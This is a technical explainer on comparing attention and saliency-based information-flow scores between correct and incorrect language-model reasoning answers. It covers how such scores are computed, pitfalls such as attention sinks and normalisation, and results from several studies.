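# Comparing information flow in correct and incorrect language-model answers as a diagnostic of reasoning failure

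## What is compared when right and wrong answers are set side by side?

A language model usually writes out its steps before answering a reasoning question. As it writes, components called attention layers carry information from the question into the steps, and from the steps into the answer. Researchers measure this flow and compare it between right and wrong answers, hoping to learn why the reasoning failed. Most use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, with about 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets).

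### How information moves inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks). The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers, or state, that begins as a simple code for the token. A stack of layers then updates this state in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the state the residual stream and notes that each layer adds its result to what is already there. After the last layer, the state at the newest position determines the probabilities for the next token.

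Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward block transforms the state at one position using nothing but that position's own numbers. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, and a head can bring in material from elsewhere in the text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. For the token at position $i$, a head computes an attention weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, based on how well the two states match. The weights for one token sum to 1. The head then adds to the state at position $i$ the quantity

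$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W,$$

where $x_j$ is the state at position $j$ and $W$ is a matrix that belongs to that head. The weight sets how much comes from position $j$, and the matrix sets what comes. A weight of 0.4 on the word "twelve" therefore shows that a head drew heavily on that position, but not what it took from there.

Attention is the only route inside the network by which information moves from one position to another. The feed-forward blocks process each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no attention layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack" but little else. Generated text also carries information between positions, because the token the model picks at one position becomes the input at the next. Anything else in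 the question that affects the answer must have passed through an attention head in some layer, which is why attention looks like a promising place to search for reasoning failures.

Information can travel from the question to the answer indirectly, passing first into a word of the reasoning, with hardly any attention running straight from answer to question. A head in layer 3 can draw only on what earlier positions hold at that same depth, so it cannot use what those positions compute in higher layers (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) found direct and indirect routes working together in Llama-2 7B, an early open-weight model from Meta. They gave it puzzles about invented creatures (lempuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are bright, Max is a lempus; is Max bright?), and its heads collected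 the answer from the question and from the written reasoning in parallel.

### One word problem, solved twice

A baker makes 60 rolls, throws away 12 that burned, packs the rest in bags of six, and sells each bag for 4 dollars. How much money does the baker take in? A model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so the same model can solve this arithmetic problem correctly on one run and get it wrong on the next.

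| Segment | Correct run | Run with a forgotten premise |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The baker problem | The baker problem |
| Reasoning trace | 60 − 12 = 48 rolls left. 48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags. 8 × 4 = 32. | 60 ÷ 6 = 10 bags. 10 × 4 = 40. |
| Final answer | 32 dollars | 40 dollars |

The rows are segments, or labelled stretches of the text, and studies define them slightly differently. *Instance-adaptive Zero-shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses the question, the prompt (an instruction such as "Let's think step by step") and the rationale, the paper's term for the reasoning trace. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering, and splits the text into question, thinking and summary, which gives the final answer.

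The baker problem and its solution are only about 75 tokens long, but Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, computes nearly three million attention weights for them. That is too many to read, so researchers condense them into flow scores. A flow score is any single number that summarises either attention or saliency from one segment to another. Saliency multiplies each attention weight by a measure of how strongly the model's output depends on it. The score is often an average over every layer and head.

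For the two baker runs, a researcher would compare the flow from question to trace, from trace to final answer, and from question straight to final answer. Nothing in the wrong run's trace reflects the burnt rolls, so one would expect less flow from question to trace in that run, but the difference could easily fail to show up in the score. The sentence about burning takes up only about ten of the question's 45 or so tokens, and the wrong run still had to use the others to find the 60, the six and the 4. The wrong trace is also shorter, which can shift an average by itself. The flow from trace to answer might look normal in both runs, since 40 does follow from "10 × 4 = 40".

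Both traces open with "60" and differ at the next token, which is a minus sign in one and a division sign in the other. The text before that token is identical, so the attention weights are identical too. Random sampling split the runs, and any difference in attention between them arose afterwards.

### What counts as a right answer

In most of these comparisons, "right" and "wrong" describe only the final answer. Yuan and colleagues call reasoning good if it produces the right answer and bad otherwise. This is practical because a program can check thousands of final answers against an answer key with almost no effort, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, whereas judging the steps reliably takes a person who reads every line.

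Grading only the final answer counts lucky solutions as correct. Suppose a third run forgets the burnt rolls and also gets the division wrong, writing 60 ÷ 6 = 8. It then computes 8 × 4 = 32, and the grader marks it correct. Wang and colleagues call such solutions false positives. In the mathematical model they tested across three benchmarks, false positives became more common as the problems got harder. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts false positives into six kinds. One is numerical coincidence, as when a model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes.

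Another kind of false positive, the miracle step, gives the paper its title. The derivation goes off course, and then the correct value appears without justification. When Mang and colleagues made their model answer without writing any reasoning, the correct answer was still among its leading candidates for 83 percent of the miracle-step problems, against 63 percent for the other false positives. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers during training. This would complicate a flow comparison, because if an answer came from memory, flow from the reasoning trace to the answer could be weak even in a run that counts as right.

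How often the label misleads depends a good deal on the question's format. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, graded answers and reasoning separately on 300 grade-school word problems much like the baker's. When they posed the problems as true-or-false questions whose correct answer was "true", Google's small model Gemma 7B chose correctly 98 percent of the time but reasoned correctly only 57 percent of the time. Models can also reason correctly but choose the wrong answer. With five options, the even smaller Llama 3.2 1B reasoned correctly on 47 percent of the problems but picked the right option on 12 percent.

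Stronger models on open-ended questions show a smaller but not trivial mismatch between right answers and sound reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and labelled the answer and the first false step separately. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, as did all 83 with a wrong answer. If faulty solutions had the same flow whether or not the answer was right, then sorting by final answer would show roughly 84 percent (130/154) of the real gap between sound and faulty reasoning. The comparison would be weaker but still usable.

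Sorting traces by their final answer may separate sound from faulty reasoning much less well for questions about a given passage. In the test set from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), 49.5 percent of the traces with at least one step that the passage did not support still ended in the right answer. The set's builders made it hard by choosing traces on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure probably does not apply to ordinary outputs.

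Labelling every step would not be enough either, because many errors are harmless, and a right answer that follows one may not be due to luck. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps a final answer depends on. In two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, more than 80 percent of the erroneous steps led to no conclusion, often because the model backtracked.

### Three claims, and who needs them

A difference in information flow between right and wrong answers can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that, over many runs, wrong answers have a lower (or higher) flow score on average than right ones. This doesn't show what went wrong in any particular answer, and longer answers or harder questions could produce the same gap.

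The stronger, diagnostic claim is that the pattern identifies the kind of failure. To support it, a researcher would need to show that a forgotten premise affects the scores differently from an arithmetic slip such as 48 ÷ 6 = 9. If every kind of mistake lowers the score in the same way, a low score can show that something went wrong but not what. Some mistakes may not lower the score at all. Xu and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which the model considered only a special case from the start and then built on that premise consistently, so the information flow looked normal throughout.

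To claim that the information flow caused the failure in the baker problem is to predict that strengthening the attention to "Twelve of them burn" before the trace goes wrong will make the model more likely to write 60 − 12. The other possibility is that the model was already set to divide 60 by six for some other reason, and the weak attention to the burnt rolls only accompanied the error. Comparing finished runs cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

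Developers who want to debug a model need flow scores to show why it answered wrongly. *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning about a given text, uses them this way. It found less flow from the question to the answer options in wrong predictions than in right ones, and interprets this as the models making too little use of the question. That interpretation is reasonable, but the lower score alone does not establish it.

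Someone running a model without an answer key would want to know which outputs to distrust, even without an explanation of the errors. A difference in average scores between right and wrong answers is not enough for this, because the individual scores may overlap almost completely. Yuan and colleagues use flow scores to choose prompts. For each question, they try several prompts and keep one whose score passes a threshold, on the theory that high flow indicates a prompt that leads to a right answer.

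Repair during generation depends most on the assumption that disrupted information flow causes the errors. StepFlow, a method from Xu and colleagues, intervenes while the model is writing. In the early layers it keeps attention from collapsing onto the current step, and in the late layers it carries a summary of each step into the next. It raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 54.9 to 66.7 percent. Forgotten premises like the baker's made up 34 percent of the errors it corrected in that model and 42 percent in another, GPT-OSS-20B. Xu and colleagues still call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved", and the caution is warranted because extra attention to the question could fix a run that was failing for some other reason.

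## How is a layer-averaged flow score computed?

A flow score is usually the absolute value of each attention weight multiplied by a gradient, averaged over heads, then over the pairs of tokens that link two segments, and then over layers. Almost every step varies between papers, and some of the variations can change which of two runs scores higher.

### From attention weights to saliency

For a text of $T$ tokens, the weights of one head in one layer form a $T \times T$ attention matrix $A$. Row $i$ holds the weights of token $i$, which sum to 1. A raw attention score uses these weights unchanged. They require no extra computation because the model already produces them, but a large weight may bring in content that doesn't affect the next token.

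Saliency tries to measure that difference. It needs a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to some chosen token. The less probable the token, the larger the loss. The gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial A_{ij}$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight $A_{ij}$ grows while the other weights in the row stay fixed. Saliency starts from the product

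$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

If the weight is 0.4 and the gradient is −0.05, their product is −0.02. Setting the weight to zero would then raise the loss by about 0.02 and make the token about 2 percent less probable. This estimate is linear, so it can be well off for a large weight. It also leaves the other weights fixed, whereas a real head that attends less to one token has to attend more to others.

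Unlike the weight, the gradient depends on what the head carries, the term $x_j W$ in the formula for a head's output. The gradient is large only if $x_j W$ points in a direction that affects the loss. When $x_j W$ is close to zero, so is the saliency, however large the weight. The gradient also shrinks when the model is nearly certain of the token, so the score depends on confidence too, as a later section explains.

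The papers on reasoning took this product from earlier work on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. For layer $\ell$ they defined the saliency matrix

$$I^{(\ell)} = \left|\,\sum_{h} A^{(\ell,h)} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}}\,\right|,$$

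where $h$ runs over the heads and $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. They then averaged the entries that ran from the example texts to the label words ("Positive", "Negative"), and separately those from the label words to the position where the model gives its answer. The flow into the label words was strong in early layers and the flow out of them in late layers. As a check, they blocked attention into the label words. This changed the model's output considerably in the first five layers and hardly at all in the last five.

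Raw attention carried some of the same information. In the later layers of GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J, Wang and colleagues used the attention from the last position to each label word to predict which label the model would choose. The AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, came close to 0.8. They were predicting the model's choice, so the result doesn't show that attention can be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

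### Why take absolute values?

The sign of the product shows whether a weight made the token more or less likely, but nearly every flow score discards it. Xu and colleagues explain that positive and negative contributions could cancel when averaged over a whole reasoning step. They add that signed scores might reveal where a model suppresses information, but this would require averaging positive and negative scores separately, which they leave to future work.

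Taking the absolute value of saliency hides whether a head supported or opposed the model's output. When the model wrote the mistaken division sign in the baker's wrong run, for example, one head might have attended to "Twelve of them burn" and made a minus sign more likely, while other parts of the model outweighed it. The head's attention to those words would have raised the loss of the division sign, so its absolute saliency would be high. The flow score would be the same if the head had made division more likely, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model used the premise.

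The score also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after summing across heads. If one head contributes +0.02 and another −0.02, summing first gives zero, while taking absolute values first gives 0.04. Wang and colleagues summed first but noted that the other order gave quite similar results on their tasks. Yuan and colleagues took the absolute value within each head, so opposite contributions from different heads don't cancel.

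### Averaging at the answer step

For a question segment $q$ and a reasoning trace $r$, the layer-averaged score of Yuan and colleagues comes to

$$F_{q\to r} = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\frac{1}{|q|\,|r|}\sum_{i\in r}\sum_{j\in q}\left|A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}}\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads per layer, and $|q|$ and $|r|$ the numbers of tokens in the two segments. (Papers disagree about which index comes first; here $i$ is always the later token, which receives the information.) The flows from question to prompt and from prompt to trace use the same formula with other segments. Everything after the absolute value is a plain average, so the order of the averages makes no difference.

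The loss is computed only at the step where the model gives its answer. A program scans the output for phrases such as "the answer is" followed by a number, stops generation there and computes the saliency. Yuan and colleagues chose this step because the last token of the output often isn't the answer, and they concede that the program misses some answers in unusual formats.

To choose between prompts, they combine the three flows into

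$$S = \lambda_1 F_{q\to p} + \lambda_2 F_{q\to r} + \lambda_3 F_{p\to r}, \qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3 = 1,$$

where $p$ is the prompt and the averages run over a selected set of layers and heads. The resulting numbers are tiny. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the best threshold between good and bad reasoning was 0.0000055. With a threshold of 0.000007 the method's accuracy fell from 65.4 to 59.8 percent. A score on this scale means little by itself, and Yuan and colleagues set a new threshold for each model and dataset.

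### Which token's loss?

When the only loss is at the answer, an average over all layers includes a last-layer value that is always zero for earlier trace tokens. The model's prediction depends only on the last layer's output at the newest position. Information that an earlier trace token draws from the question in that layer therefore cannot reach the answer, so its gradient there is exactly zero. *Label Words are Anchors* also uses a loss that concerns only the label predicted at the last position. The flow into the label words must therefore be zero in the final layer, so part of its decline with depth is built into the score.

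Xu and colleagues avoid this by giving each row its own loss. For every token in the text, they compute the gradient of that token's loss with respect to the attention weights used to predict it. This takes one backward pass through the model per token, where Yuan and colleagues need one per answer, and the reasoning models in the study could write up to 32,768 tokens. (The published formula pairs token $t$ with row $t$ of the attention matrix. Read literally, this would give zero, because the model predicts a token from the position before it, so anyone reimplementing the score should shift the row by one.)

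In the baker problem, a single loss at "40" gives a score for how much the trace's attention to the question affected the final answer. A separate loss for each token shows what the model drew on when it wrote the division sign, which is where the run went wrong. Per-token losses seem better suited to finding a forgotten premise, but they miss delayed effects, such as a premise that the model reads early and uses only several steps later. With either method, influence on "40" is influence on a wrong answer, so a strong flow could mean that the model relied heavily on the question but misread it.

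### Normalising rows and pooling by step

Xu and colleagues first average the absolute saliency over heads to get $I^{(\ell)}_{ij}$. They then divide each entry by the total of its row:

$$s^{(\ell)}_{ij} = \frac{I^{(\ell)}_{ij}}{\sum_{k\le i} I^{(\ell)}_{ik} + \varepsilon}.$$

The constant $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ only prevents division by zero. After this step, an entry is the share of token $i$'s total influence that comes from token $j$. To turn tokens into steps, they average over every pair of tokens that links step $a$ to a later step $b$, and then over the layers:

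$$M^{(\ell)}_{b\leftarrow a} = \frac{1}{|a|\,|b|}\sum_{i\in b}\sum_{j\in a} s^{(\ell)}_{ij}, \qquad \bar{M}_{b\leftarrow a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} M^{(\ell)}_{b\leftarrow a}.$$

A step can be the question, a stretch of the trace or the final summary. Punctuation and line breaks mark most of the boundaries between steps, and the program placed 99 percent of the boundaries correctly in 100 traces that the researchers checked by hand. The entries with $a = b$ measure how much a step depends on itself. For each layer, Xu and colleagues average these entries over the thinking steps to get a thinking self-intensity, and use the summary's own entry as the summary's self-intensity.

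For example, suppose a model has two layers, and the only text before one token of its final answer is two question tokens and three trace tokens. The influence of these five tokens on the answer token is [4, 2, 1, 1, 2] in layer 1 and [1, 1, 2, 2, 4] in layer 2. The values in each layer add up to 10.

| | Question tokens, normalised | Trace tokens, normalised | Question mean | Trace mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
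| Layer 1 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Layer 2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Average of the layers | | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The answer token depends mostly on the question in layer 1 and mostly on the trace in layer 2, but the layer-averaged scores for the question and the trace are equal. A token that depended equally on all five earlier tokens in both layers would get the same two scores.

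The tie also depends on mean pooling, which divides by the number of tokens in each segment. If the researcher adds up the shares instead, the question gets 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, an average of 0.40, and the trace averages 0.60. The sum measures the share of influence from the whole trace, while the mean measures the share from a typical trace token. They react differently when a segment grows longer, which matters a lot when wrong answers have longer traces. Xu and colleagues chose the mean to suppress noise from individual tokens, accepting some loss of fine detail. Averaging over a segment can hide the influence of a single decisive word, such as "burn" in the baker problem.

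Normalisation matters when layers differ in scale. Without it, the example still gives a tie, at 2.0 each, because both rows happen to have the same total. If all the influences in layer 1 were ten times as large, the normalised scores wouldn't change, but the unnormalised averages would become 15.5 for the question and 8.0 for the trace, and layer 1 would determine the result almost alone. If a few layers of a real model have much larger gradients than the rest, a score like that of Yuan and colleagues mostly describes those layers. Normalising weights every layer equally, but it discards the total, so the score doesn't distinguish a token that barely depended on anything from one that depended heavily on the text.

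Normalised scores are shares of a total, so adding text can lower them. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Concise and Organized Perception Facilitates Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured flow between sentences in logic puzzles, normalised for each receiving sentence. In the first five layers of Llama-2 13B, the premise where the proof should start had a mean score of 0.34 for the first reasoning step. Shuffling the premises lowered the score to 0.20, and adding irrelevant ones lowered it to 0.08. Some of the second drop is probably arithmetic, since the same total was divided among more sentences. Shuffling had less effect in the last five layers, where the score fell only from 0.28 to 0.25.

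In *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of pooling to study soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the question in place of words. To check whether one soft-prompt token dominated, they summed each token's influence over the whole question and trace and flagged any token with more than ten times the soft-prompt average. Summing does not distort this comparison because the same question and trace follow every soft-prompt token. For the flow from the soft prompt to the later half of the trace, they took a mean in the last layer only. That score can be above zero only if the loss covers the trace tokens, for the reason given above.

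| Paper | Absolute value taken | Pooling | Normalised? | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | After summing heads | Mean over token pairs | No | Each separately |
| Liu and colleagues | Within each head | Mean between sentences | Yes, by receiving sentence | First five or last five |
| Yuan and colleagues | Within each head | Mean between segments | No | All, or a selected set |
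| Fan and colleagues | After summing heads | Mean between segments; sum for single soft-prompt tokens | No | Each separately, or the last |
| Xu and colleagues | Within each head | Mean between steps | Yes, by token | All, or the lowest or highest quarter |

With so many differences, readers can't compare gap sizes across papers. At best they can compare the gaps' directions, and only if the segments and layers match.

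### Attention sinks

Another problem with raw attention is that language models give much of it to a few tokens that carry little content, most often the first one in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, calls these tokens attention sinks. In Llama and other widely used models, the first token, often just a marker that opens the text, receives the most attention in 98 percent of heads. Punctuation and words with little meaning can also act as sinks.

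A common explanation for attention sinks is that each row of attention weights must sum to 1. Even when no token is relevant, a head's attention has to go somewhere, and placing it on a token with little content does little harm. Two experiments support this. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) used attention weights that need not sum to 1, and sinks did not appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the rule but added a gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero. Without the gate, the first token received as much as 83 percent of the attention in one layer. Adding the gate reduced its average share across layers from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent.

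Sinks may still be useful. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that they keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much as it passes through many layers. On that view, a head that attends heavily to the first token is mostly leaving the state unchanged. It would be wrong to count that attention as information from the question.

Including the first token in the question segment distorts the flow score because that token is an attention sink, which draws a large share of the attention. For example, a trace token in the baker problem might have 60 tokens before it, 45 of them in the question. If we ignore its attention to itself, and the first token receives 46.7 percent of the attention while the other 59 share the rest equally, the question's mean score is 0.019 and the trace's is 0.009. The question appears to matter twice as much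 per token, entirely because of the sink. If the sink's share falls to 40 percent, every other question token gets about 13 percent more attention, yet the question's score falls by 2 percent. A researcher comparing these two runs would conclude that the second made less use of the question, even though it paid more attention to the question's actual words.

Leaving the first token out of the segment prevents this reversal, but the score will still rise and fall with the sink's share unless the researcher also rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. The survey's rule for finding other sinks is to flag any token whose total attention, summed over all rows, exceeds the average token's total by some large factor, such as 1,000. Every row sums to 1, so the average total is always 1 and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens. A factor of 1,000 therefore can't flag anything in a text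 of fewer than 1,000 tokens, and short problems like the baker's need a much lower factor.

Attention sinks should distort saliency less than raw attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks store surplus attention that may add nothing to the head's output. If so, the gradient is small and cancels the large attention weight. Many repair methods still use raw attention because calculating gradients during generation takes a lot of compute. For example, Xu and colleagues use saliency for diagnosis in StepFlow, but the part of the method that works on early layers adjusts attention weights, which they describe as a lightweight proxy.

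### Attention rollout and attention flow

The scores so far are averages of values computed separately for each layer, so they can miss information that reaches the answer indirectly, through a word of the trace. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods that follow such paths, "attention rollout" and "attention flow". Despite the similar names, their calculations differ from those of "information flow" in the later reasoning papers.

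Both methods begin by allowing for the residual stream. They average the attention over heads and mix it half and half with the identity matrix $\mathbb{1}$, which stands for a token keeping its own state:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}.$$

Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers,

$$R^{(\ell)} = \hat{A}^{(\ell)}\,\hat{A}^{(\ell-1)}\cdots \hat{A}^{(1)},$$

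so that an entry of $R^{(\ell)}$ adds up all the paths from an input token to a position in layer $\ell$. Each path counts as the product of the weights along it. Attention flow treats the same network as a system of pipes, with each weight as the capacity of one pipe, and computes the greatest amount that could run from one end to the other. A single path then carries as much as its narrowest pipe.

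Suppose the answer token attends to "48" with a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, "48" attends to "burn" with a weight of 0.5 in layer 1, and no other route connects "burn" to the answer. Halving both weights to account for the residual stream gives 0.3 and 0.25. Rollout assigns the path 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and attention flow assigns it 0.25. A layer-averaged question-to-answer score would be zero for this pair because the answer never attends to "burn" directly.

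Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. In the top layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. In the third layer, raw attention's correlation was slightly negative. The advantage of rollout and attention flow nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model. There, the comparison was with gradients instead, and all three methods had top-layer correlations between 0.09 and 0.14.

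Those models let every token attend to the whole sentence. In the models in this literature, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would then favour the first tokens unless researchers correct for how many tokens each position can attend to. Attention sinks make this bias worse. If every token in every layer gave 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token, rollout through 32 layers would attribute all but about 0.02 percent of the information to that token. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extended attention flow to models that generate text, but the computation required remains a barrier for long traces. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimate, it grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a trace ten times as long takes about 10,000 times as much.

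## Do the scores differ when a model is prompted to reason step by step?

Before reasoning models became common, researchers used an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" or a few worked examples to get ordinary models to write out their steps. Most comparisons of information flow from that period found that wrong answers draw less on the question than right ones do, but they show the gap in charts without giving numbers, and none reports a significance test for it.

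*Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (2023), an early study, scored how strongly each preceding token affected the answer. It used questions from GSM8K and from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For wrong answers only, it also computed a contrastive score, which measures what made the model prefer the wrong answer to the right one. This score therefore can't be used to compare right and wrong answers. Later studies examined attention between whole segments instead of single tokens.

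### Fifty right answers and fifty wrong ones

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues first made heat maps of four GSM8K runs by Qwen-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Two runs used the instruction "Let's think step by step" and two used "Don't think. Just feel.", with one right and one wrong answer for each. In the right runs, the maps showed information flowing from the question to the instruction, and from both to the trace. They then randomly sampled 50 right and 50 wrong answers to see whether this held more widely. The right answers had higher mean scores for all three flows.

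Yuan and colleagues show the means only as bars in a chart, so the size of the gap is unknown. In the checklist attached to the paper, they acknowledge that they didn't report error bars suitably. They also don't describe controlling for length or pairing right and wrong answers to the same question.

The clearest layer-by-layer difference between right and wrong runs was in the flow from question to instruction, which peaked in shallow layers (those near the input) when the answer was right. The flow from instruction to trace rose slightly towards the later layers in right runs. The flow from question to trace, where a forgotten premise like the baker's should show up, was lower and fairly even across most layers in both right and wrong runs. Yuan and colleagues saw similar patterns in other models, including Llama-2 13B on CommonsenseQA, but they concede that their conclusions may not hold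 for every model.

The shallow peak is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. The instruction comes before the trace, so two runs with the same question and instruction have identical attention weights there, and their saliency can differ only through the gradient. Any other part of the gap must come from differences between the questions or instructions, so it isn't evidence that the model lost track of the question while reasoning.

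The choice of instruction alone could explain some of the gap. Qwen-14B solved 58 percent of GSM8K with "Let's think step by step" and 26 percent with "Don't think. Just feel." Yuan and colleagues don't say how the 100 runs were divided between the two. If the split was even, about 69 percent of the right answers but only 36 percent of the wrong ones would have come from the first instruction. Comparing right and wrong answers would then partly mean comparing the two instructions, one of which tends to produce very short traces.

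### Choosing a prompt by its score

Yuan and colleagues used the weighted sum of the three flows to choose among nine prompts, which ranged from "Let's think about this logically" to "It's a beautiful day." One version tries the prompts in a fixed order and stops at the first whose score passes the threshold. The other runs all nine, keeps the three with the highest scores, and takes the majority answer.

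They report gains of 2 to 4 percent over the best single prompt. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen-14B on six datasets, the voting version gained 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, averaging 2.3. On GSM8K, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 64.5 to 66.3 percent, or about 24 more correct answers out of 1,319. The threshold version gained only 0.1 points on average and did worse than the best single prompt in five of the twelve comparisons.

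Using only the highest-scoring prompt tests the score more directly, because it involves no voting. Yuan and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on three datasets: MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; Causal Judgement, a set of yes-or-no questions about causes; and Tracking Shuffled Objects, a set of questions about who holds what after a series of swaps.

| How the answer is chosen | MMLU | Causal Judgement | Tracking Shuffled Objects |
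|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine prompts | 43.4% | 8.4% | 22.8% |
| Prompt with the highest flow score | 53.0% | 15.5% | 36.8% |
| Best single prompt | 56.7% | 16.0% | 40.0% |
| Vote among the three highest scores | 59.7% | 19.3% | 42.4% |

Choosing prompts by flow score clearly works better than choosing them at random. It doesn't beat using the same good prompt for every question, but that comparison is demanding because nobody knows the best prompt in advance. A score that favoured generally good prompts, regardless of the question, could produce the results in the second row of the table.

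Voting accounts for some of the remaining gain, but the paper doesn't include a vote among the three best prompts, so it is hard to say how much. A plain vote among seven prompts, leaving out the two worst, came within 0.3 points of the flow-based vote for Llama 3 8B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. On GSM8K it fell 8.5 points short, so the score did add something there. The Causal Judgement figures are also odd, because guessing yes or no should score about 50 percent. Many of the "wrong" answers were probably in a format the grading program didn't recognise.

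### Soft prompts and worked examples

High flow from a prompt can also accompany wrong answers. In their study of trained soft prompts, Fan and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong ones had a higher mean flow from the soft prompt to the later half of the trace in the last layer. They suggest that a soft prompt helps the model understand the question and begin, but can conflict with the question and the earlier steps if the model keeps drawing on it. They don't name the model or dataset behind this comparison, and they report no numbers, significance test, length control or same-question pairing.

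In a further 100 examples, the heavy late flow was much more common when a single soft-prompt token dominated the shallow layers. Fan and colleagues used both patterns in a repair method. The method checks what share of tokens in the later half of the trace draw unusually heavily on the soft prompt. If the share is high, it masks the dominant soft-prompt token, removes the smallest values from the others, and has the model answer again.

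The method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 65.5 to 67.6 percent on GSM8K and from 38.5 to 42.5 percent on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Applying the same masking to every question, without the check, gave only 65.8 and 39.9 percent. This is fairly good evidence that the flow score carries information about individual runs, because masking randomly chosen runs should help at most about as much as masking all of them.

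Worked examples can also distract a model. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which Llama 3 8B copied the fact that each jar holds 160 quarters from the example into its solution to a different problem. They argue that an example affects the answer mostly by shaping the reasoning trace, so a score computed only at the answer, like Yuan and colleagues', can miss this influence. They therefore computed saliency at every output step.

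To find suitable errors, they ran the GSM8K test 45 times, each time with a different worked example. The choice of example changed the outcome for about 85 percent of the questions. They then took questions that the model got right more than 90 percent of the time, paired them with examples that had led to wrong answers, and sorted 180 of these failures by hand:

| Type of error | Failures |
|---|---|
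| Copied information from the example | 17 |
| Calculation mistake | 41 |
| Faulty reasoning step | 57 |
| Repeated output | 65 |

Yan and colleagues inspected the saliency of ten failures of each type, looking for a token in the worked example that had received little information from surrounding tokens but strongly affected the output at the point of the error. They found one in all ten copying errors and in 17 of the 20 calculation and reasoning errors, but in only about two of the ten repetitions. From this they estimate that distraction caused about 60 percent of the failures.

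That estimate assumes the pattern is rare when the model answers correctly. Yan and colleagues show two correct runs without it, but they don't count how often it occurs in correct runs, and they note that the pattern doesn't always affect the output. They could have tested this assumption well with their data, since the same questions had many correct runs with other examples.

### When reasoning turns a right answer wrong

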